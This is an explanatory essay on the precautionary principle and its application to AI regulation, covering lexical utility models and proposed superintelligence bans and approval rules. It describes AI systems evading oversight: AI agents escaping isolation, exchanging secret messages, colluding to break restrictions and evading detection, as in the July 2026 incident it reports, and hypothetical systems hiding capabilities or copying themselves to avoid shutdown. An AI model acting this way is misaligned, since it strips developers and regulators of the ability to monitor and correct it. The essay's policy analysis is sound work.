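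According to Stefánsson, Peterson replied in a 2017 rejoinder that his results require only that likelihoods can be compared, even if the decision-maker doesn't know how to compare them. Peterson also appealed to an earlier formal result to answer the charge that the precaution premise's advice depends on how one divides up the scenarios. Stefánsson defends the premise in a similar way, pointing out that some standard decision theories have this feature too. In the nuclear example he would merge the five scenarios, since they have the same outcomes, and the premise would then favour the safer method. He concedes that the premise should apply only where each act has one possible fatal outcome, but argues that if the PP goes wrong even there, the general principle must be false.

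Stefánsson also proved a stronger theorem, which drops dominance and weakens the Archimedean condition. The weaker condition requires that a better chance of ordinary benefits can sometimes at least make up for a non-negligible increase in the risk of catastrophe. It doesn't require an exact balance, so Steel's objection to Peterson no longer applies. Together with the precaution premise and a technical assumption, the weaker condition still leads to cyclic preferences.

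Defenders of the PP must therefore choose whether an ordinary benefit can ever justify a non-negligible increase in the risk of catastrophe. Steel told Stefánsson that he reads the results as showing which principles of standard decision theory a supporter of the PP must reject. That position is coherent, but someone who says that no ordinary benefit can ever justify such an increase holds an absolutist view, and Steel himself writes that defenders often dismiss absolutist readings of the PP as unfair distortions.

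### Lexical utilities

In 2021, the philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches developed a model that accepts this consequence. They give each outcome two scores. The first is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't, and the second measures ordinary costs and benefits. They compare policies by the expected value of the first score and use the second only to break ties. This ranking is called lexical because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

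Let p(A) be the probability that policy A leads to catastrophe. Its expected first score is EU₁(A) = −p(A), and EU₂(A) is its expected ordinary utility. Policy B is better than A if EU₁(B) > EU₁(A), or if EU₁(B) = EU₁(A) and EU₂(B) > EU₂(A).

The lexical utility model helps with three difficulties in Steel's account. Steel's rule is qualitative and doesn't directly use numerical probabilities, while the model can use them. The model can also rank policies that each carry some risk of catastrophe, whereas Steel's procedure might reject them all because the evidence against each is about equally strong. Finally, it shows how the PP differs from standard decision theory. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson (2024) writes that the model satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. Continuity implies that, however bad an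 outcome is, a gamble that might lead to it can be acceptable if the risk is small enough and the prize large enough.

The table below compares the lexical model with ordinary expected utility. All the numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that a catastrophe has a utility of −200,000.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Ordinary gain | Total expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2% | 1,000 | −3,000 |
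| Cautious | 1% | 10 | −1,990 |
| Slightly bold | 1.001% | 1,000 | −1,002 |

Both methods rank the cautious policy above the bold one, since doubling the risk of catastrophe is a large increase in risk for the extra gain. They rank the slightly bold policy differently. It adds only one chance in 100,000 of catastrophe and brings a hundred times the ordinary gain, so its expected utility is higher than the cautious policy's. The lexical model still ranks the cautious policy higher, and would do so even if the gain were a billion.

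According to Stefánsson, Bartha and DesRoches defend the model mainly by arguing that it accurately describes how people reason about precaution in actual cases. They also argue that it is practical, because in many high-stakes decisions nobody knows the probabilities and values well enough to calculate expected utilities, and a simple ranking gives officials a clear reason to act. In *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), Bartha and Steel extend the model to decisions about how to divide resources among several possible catastrophes. If the catastrophes are equally bad and more than one can occur, the aim is to minimise their expected number. If they are "terminal", meaning that nothing that happens afterwards makes any difference, the aim is instead to minimise the probability that one occurs.

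These aims can conflict. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one plan leaves a 10 per cent chance of two catastrophes together, and another leaves a 15 per cent chance of exactly one. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.2 under the first plan and 0.15 under the second, so the second is better if people can recover. If either catastrophe would end humanity, the first plan is better, because the chance of extinction is 10 per cent rather than 15.

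Steel and Bartha also argue that the model can recommend a balance between preventing disasters and other concerns, even though it always gives priority to avoiding catastrophe. The model concerns the risk of catastrophe in the long run, and a country that spent everything on preventing one disaster might become too poor to prevent the next. The model could therefore support funding schools and hospitals, though only because they reduce the risk of catastrophe. In a working paper, Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) generalise the model to include ethical catastrophes, such as serious discrimination, and to make ordinary expected utility a special case. They were concerned with policies that bar men who have sex with men from donating blood as a precaution against HIV.

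### Stefánsson's trilemma

The slightly bold policy looks like a counterexample to the lexical model, and Stefánsson argues that attempts to avoid such cases create new problems. He imagines a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown during an epidemic. Suppose it counts 1,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe (the number is invented). Its experts agree that without a lockdown there would be at most 999, and the government decides that the economic gain justifies staying open. Then an unreliable expert predicts 1,000, just one more patient. Because this expert might be right, the model now implies that no economic gain, however large, could justify staying open.

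A defender could say that the boundary of catastrophe is vague, so one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. Stefánsson then imagines a series of policies, each adding one patient and enough economic gain to make it better than the one before. The series eventually reaches a policy that is clearly catastrophic and therefore worse than the first, so the government's choices form a cycle.

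The defender could add that somewhere in the series it is indeterminate which of two neighbouring policies is better. Stefánsson asks what the government should do then. It can still go round in the circle if it may choose either policy, and it is paralysed if it may choose neither. Sunstein made the same complaint about paralysis against the PP. The lexical model therefore leads to extreme sensitivity to tiny differences, circular choices or paralysis.

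One could reply that the boundary isn't arbitrary, because 999 might be the number of patients that hospitals can treat. Stefánsson answers that even then the difference is one patient who goes without intensive care, which is tragic but can't justify treating the policies so differently. A better reply is that some catastrophes have a natural boundary. Stefánsson allows that human extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction, so the lockdown problem need not arise there.

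The same difficulty arises with probabilities. Before physicists at CERN started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. CERN's safety review found no danger. Stefánsson thinks the critics were almost certainly wrong, but that nobody could justifiably put the probability at exactly zero. Under the lexical model, any additional chance of extinction would have ruled out the experiment. If officials ignore risks below some cut-off, a tiny increase in probability can push a risk above it. If they make the cut-off vague, they again face circular choices or paralysis. Stefánsson considers this version of the trilemma less troubling, and suspects that Bartha, DesRoches and Steel would accept that tiny differences in the risk of extinction can be decisive.

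He also accepts much of their practical defence. His examples require unrealistically exact predictions, and he grants that the lexical model may lead to better decisions than its rivals in many important cases. No real estimate could distinguish a 1.001 per cent risk from a 1 per cent risk, so sensible officials would treat the two as equal and choose the policy with the larger gain. But they would still have to decide how large a difference they may ignore, and the lexical model has no rule for this.

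## Applying Steel's account to the regulation of advanced AI

Steel wrote about threats to health and the environment, and nobody appears to have applied his account to AI in print. Any such application is therefore a reconstruction. It needs a harm condition and a knowledge condition that Steel never discussed, and it depends on facts about AI that experts dispute.

### Uncertainty about extinction and the duty to regulate

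The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the nearest published argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They grant that scientists disagree about whether this threat exists and how likely it is, but argue that this disagreement doesn't excuse inaction under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. They also cite an advisory opinion on seabed mining, in which an international tribunal held that states owe a duty of diligence wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

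They agree with the MPP up to this point, but they also argue that states have a positive duty to regulate AI and to cooperate in doing so, which they derive partly from the human right to life. They would also shift the burden of proof, so that no company could sell an AI product until people fully understood its potential adverse effects. They concede that this shift doesn't yet have enough international support, and that on a weaker reading the PP justifies regulation without requiring it.

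The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote as an opponent, argues that regulating AI for existential risk would slow progress that brings extraordinary benefits, and that governments should wait until regulators know more. The MPP rules out the argument for waiting but not the argument about benefits. A government that examined the danger and still judged the benefits more important would comply with the MPP but violate the duty that Druzin and colleagues defend, because that duty depends on their extra claims.

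Their burden of proof would also be hard to reconcile with Steel's consistency requirement. If a company must wait until everyone fully understands what its product might do, the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to stop it. Nobody fully understands what would happen if governments halted AI development either, so the same standard would count against the halt.

It is less clear that Steel's reasons for the MPP apply to AI. The harmful delays he cites come from health and environmental policy, and Boyer noted that a new field needs its own evidence. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, gives an example from technology policy, the failure of Congress to regulate social media, but this is one senator's example, and critics of regulation could answer with their own. Steel's explanation of the delays fits AI better than his historical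 examples do, since a few companies profit now from a technology whose worst effects are uncertain and lie in the future. Druzin and colleagues add that people may get only one chance to keep control of advanced AI. If so, a record of past mistakes could never accumulate, and the lack of one is a weak argument against precaution.

### What the knowledge condition would have to settle

Steel's version of the precautionary principle for climate change requires a plausible mechanism by which an activity could lead to catastrophe. For AI, the mechanism people most often propose is loss of control. Developers would build a system that is more capable than humans and pursues goals the developers didn't intend. The system would then prevent them from shutting it down, for example by hiding what it can do or copying itself across the internet.

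Events in 2026 provided evidence for the early steps. According to the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own in July, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated in August and concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how an evaluation was scored. This is direct evidence that AI agents can escape isolation, coordinate and evade notice for a time, but there is no comparable evidence that they could withstand a determined effort to stop them or that they would try to take power.

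Many people who work on advanced AI are alarmed by it. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, *Pacing the Frontier* asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". By contrast, the policy lawyers Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock assume that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, had earlier dismissed runaway-machine scenarios as having "no basis in reality".

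These people disagree about different things. Someone who thinks loss of control has a 1 per cent chance of happening and someone who thinks it has a 30 per cent chance can agree that the mechanism is plausible, which is enough to meet Steel's condition. The Chamber of Progress denies that the mechanism is plausible. To answer it, officials would need to know whether training can produce systems with dangerous goals that developers fail to detect, and whether such a system could keep control once people resisted. Counting signatures won't settle either question, although employees of AI companies may have seen evidence that outsiders haven't.

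The evidence seems to meet the plausible mechanism condition. But this condition is easy to meet, and it also applies to any precaution against AI.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban its development, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules, and would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

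A version of the PP that supports the ban might require governments to prohibit building a kind of AI if there is a plausible mechanism by which building it could lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The ban fails the consistency test if there is also a plausible mechanism by which the ban itself would lead to the same result.

The most obvious argument that a ban on superintelligence is inconsistent involves rival developers. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that overly restrictive regulation could drive AI development to countries with less oversight. If American companies stopped, a less cautious developer abroad might build superintelligence first. This would make the ban inconsistent only if the ban made matters worse. If a foreign developer would have built an equally dangerous system anyway, the ban is useless, which is a good reason to reject it but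 doesn't make it inconsistent.

This scenario also depends on the danger that the ban is meant to prevent. A foreign developer can lose control of superintelligence only if superintelligence is hard to control, so the scenario requires all the original argument's assumptions plus one about how rivals would behave. Officials could therefore adopt a stricter knowledge condition that excluded the rival scenario but kept the original one. The ban fares better here under Steel's test than the invasion of Iraq did, where stricter conditions eliminated the case for war first.

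Other routes to catastrophe don't have this structure. A hostile government that kept control of a superintelligent system could use it to subjugate everyone else. Or terrorists might use existing AI to engineer a virus, and countries that had stopped development might lack the tools to design a vaccine in time. Neither scenario requires anyone to lose control of an AI, so someone who doubts that superintelligence is hard to control could find both plausible. If officials find them as well supported as loss of control, this version of the PP recommends both for and against the ban.

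The result then depends on what other countries would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the ban American companies would build superintelligence first, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that a less cautious rival's superintelligence would have a 20 per cent chance of causing one. If the rival has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding under the ban, the total risk falls to 6 per cent. If the rival's chance is 70 per cent, the total risk rises to 14 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is the same with or without the ban. Steel's qualitative rule can't make this comparison, but the lexical utility model can if someone supplies the probabilities.

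Some industry leaders attach the same condition to a slowdown. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. A ban under an enforceable treaty would pass the consistency test much more easily than a ban in one country. Sanders and Casar would seek such agreements, but their domestic ban does not depend on reaching them.

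Whether a ban on advanced AI passes Steel's test also depends on which harms it targets. If AI could soon cure common diseases, delaying those cures might leave many millions of people to suffer, and a ban would fail under the criterion of catastrophe that Steel applied to climate change. Supporters of a ban can avoid this by limiting the target to extinction and permanent disempowerment, from which nobody recovers. That choice is ethically defensible, but it doesn't follow from Steel's test.

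### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by the news outlet Transformer. The corresponding version of the PP is that if there is a plausible mechanism by which releasing a model could lead to catastrophe, the developer must not release it until a regulator has examined it and found adequate safeguards.

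The principle that justifies this precaution is less likely to also rule it out. Companies could continue their research during the review, so a rival would gain at most the time the review takes. The review could cause a catastrophe only if a model were essential to some defence, attackers struck while it was under review, and the regulator refused defenders early access. Each of these could happen, but the case for all three happening together is much weaker than the case for loss of control. A provision for emergency access would weaken it further.

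It is more doubtful that approval would achieve its purpose. The July incident involved agents inside a company, so a rule about release wouldn't have applied to them. This is presumably why ARI and its co-signatories asked for examination before both internal and external deployment. If the aim is to prevent loss of control, a rule limited to public release leaves out some of the most dangerous cases.

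The standard of approval also matters. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues that testers can learn a great deal about a model but can't yet say when they have tested enough to call it safe. A regulator who required proof of safety might therefore approve nothing, which would amount to a ban on new releases and raise the same questions about rivals and lost defences. A regulator who approved whatever passed the available tests would avoid a ban, but might let a dangerous model through and give the public false confidence in it.

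Evaluation deadlines can conflict with the MPP. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviewed a framework in which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate models before release. The centre couldn't block a model, and a developer could release one if the evaluation wasn't finished in time. The paper concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that the centre had the capacity to carry out evaluations. Under such a deadline, the less the evaluators know, the more likely a model is to be released unexamined. A government could defend the deadline by pointing to the drawbacks of delay, but if it simply treats an unfinished evaluation as permission, it makes uncertainty a reason for inaction, which the MPP rules out.

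### Which measures efficiency can compare

Steel's efficiency requirement doesn't necessarily favour approval before release over a ban on superintelligence, even though approval would cost far less, because the two measures have different aims. The ban is meant to ensure that superintelligence never exists. Under an approval requirement, developers could build it, and a regulator would then decide whether they could sell it.

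Efficiency is more useful for comparing ways to keep dangerous models off the market. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Most models could then be released without prior approval. If the government could identify the dangerous ones in time, the draft's approach would meet the same target as prior approval at lower cost, so efficiency would favour it. But if officials usually learned of a danger only after release, when people might already have copied the model, the saving would be irrelevant.

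The same reasoning applies to the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, this version consisted of transparency requirements, independent audits, incident reports, an emergency authority and limits on state law. Someone who aims to discover dangerous behaviour quickly could prefer the Act to prior approval because it is cheaper. Someone who aims to stop every dangerous release would first have to show that audits and emergency powers are enough to do that.

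*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that European Union measures must be suitable, necessary and balanced, which limits how much evaluation regulators may demand from the developers of the most advanced models. Steel's efficiency resembles the requirement of necessity, since both exclude needlessly burdensome measures, but Steel's account has no separate requirement of balance. Under EU law, a court could find an evaluation necessary for safety and still strike it down because its burden is too heavy for what it achieves. Under Steel's account, the least burdensome consistent precaution that meets the target is proportionate, so officials must do any such balancing when they choose the target.

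### One model or the whole series

Regulators who examine models one at a time may never find a reason to act. Suppose that a version of the PP applies once an activity carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that each new model adds an independent risk of 0.1 per cent. No single release reaches the threshold, but twenty together carry a risk of almost 2 per cent. The same problem arises for any threshold above zero.

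Stefánsson gives a similar example about farming. A regulator with a threshold might accept every chemical in a set and yet have to reject the set as a whole, even if the chemicals don't interact. The regulator therefore can't safely judge chemicals one application at a time, but would have to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever propose. Stefánsson proves that this conflict follows from combining a threshold with a modest willingness to accept catastrophic risks below it in exchange for ordinary benefits. He also notes that many other decision rules have trouble with small harms that add up. AI may be a harder case than his chemicals because AI systems do interact, and the agents at OpenAI were dangerous partly because they found one another.

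In *Time for caution*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) examines how such risks build up over time. She argues that a precautionary principle can guard against procrastination only if it constrains a whole sequence of choices. But such a principle also invites procrastination. The threshold is usually vague, so one more step never clearly crosses it, and people tend to ignore risks they have already survived. If a government allows a 0.5 per cent risk every year and restarts its count each January, its count never reaches 1 per cent, however many years it continues.

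Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, applies Thoma's argument to AI. The PP gives officials no reason to stop one slightly more advanced model if they consider it alone, because the added risk is tiny and the benefits may be large, but it probably recommends caution if they consider all such models together. Vredenburgh sees nothing in the PP that determines which scope officials should use, and expects politicians to choose a short one, as they have with climate change. She even suggests that the PP would probably require the release of a single model. That seems too strong, because the PP recommends nothing when it isn't triggered, and the case for release would come from ordinary considerations of benefit.

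Vredenburgh also draws on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover, and risks that accumulate as many institutions come to depend on AI. She compares accumulating risk to a financial crisis. Because a bank in difficulty can borrow from another, banks can run down their reserves for decades with little visible effect, until a shock arrives that the whole system can no longer absorb. Risks that build up this way may cause no early accident to prompt regulation. She recommends monitoring the whole system's resilience, as central banks do with stress tests.

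Consistency helps a little, because a fair application of the test should use the same scope on both sides. Officials who count the danger of a whole series of models must also count the combined side effects of restricting all of them. They can't compare the danger of twenty years of AI development with the side effects of a single month's delay. But consistency doesn't determine which scope to use, since a rule about single releases and a rule about the series can each be consistent.

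If the safety target is to keep total risk below 1 per cent over twenty years, it covers every approval in that period. Regulators can then treat the 1 per cent as a budget, and each approval uses up some of it, even if the system turns out well. With a ban on a whole class of systems, regulators have to decide less often whether one more system would push the total risk too high than they would if they approved each model separately. To apply the budget, they would need rough estimates of each model's risk. Scientific uncertainty makes such estimates unreliable, but the MPP forbids regulators to treat an unmeasured risk as zero.

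### Alternatives to precaution

Winter and Bullock think the precautionary principle (PP) gives little guidance about what to regulate, because it starts from ignorance of the risks it is supposed to address. This is a fair description of the Meta-Precautionary Principle, but less so of a specific version of the PP, such as one that names loss of control as the harm and requires approval before release.

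As an alternative, Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare to regulate. Officials would collect information from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, write definitions that they can update quickly, and build the capacity to test models. These measures would cost companies little and are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so they pass the consistency test easily. They also fit the MPP because, as Winter and Bullock argue, institutions take years to build and a government that waits for certainty may run out of time. However, Winter and Bullock would hold back stricter rules until "it becomes clear that regulation is needed", which would violate the MPP if it means waiting until experts agree. A supporter could avoid this problem by stating in advance what evidence would trigger stricter rules, such as a second escape like the one in July.

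In AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), Bronwyn Howell, who studies the regulation of new technologies, argues that regulators took their risk-management frameworks from the PP and designed them for older AI systems that analyse large data sets. She thinks they suit large language models poorly, and prefers rules for specific applications to overarching regulation. This works well where the harm depends on the use. A hospital and a bank can face quite different dangers from the same model, and a separate version of the PP for each would allow more proportionate precautions. But the agents that escaped in July were still being evaluated and had not yet been put to a particular use. Regulating each application separately also divides the danger into small parts, any of which may look acceptable alone.

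The innovation principle asks governments to consider how their rules will affect innovation. The economist Kim Kaivanto (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that weak forms of this principle and the PP are compatible, because both require regulators to consider two possible errors, blocking a safe technology and allowing a harmful one. In Kaivanto's view, regulators should stop a technology when the expected loss from wrongly allowing it is much greater than the expected loss from wrongly blocking it, and let it proceed when the reverse is true. When neither loss is much greater, they should wait and monitor, for instance by letting companies experiment on a small scale for a limited time.

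This is close to the flexible cost-benefit analysis that Steel's reply to the triviality charge doesn't defeat, and it has the same difficulty, since regulators need some idea of the expected costs before they can compare them. Waiting is compatible with the MPP if the experiments produce the missing evidence, regulators act on it, and they can contain what they are testing. They can usually contain a new medical service, but containment of AI agents can fail without the developer knowing, as it did when OpenAI wrongly believed that its agents were isolated.
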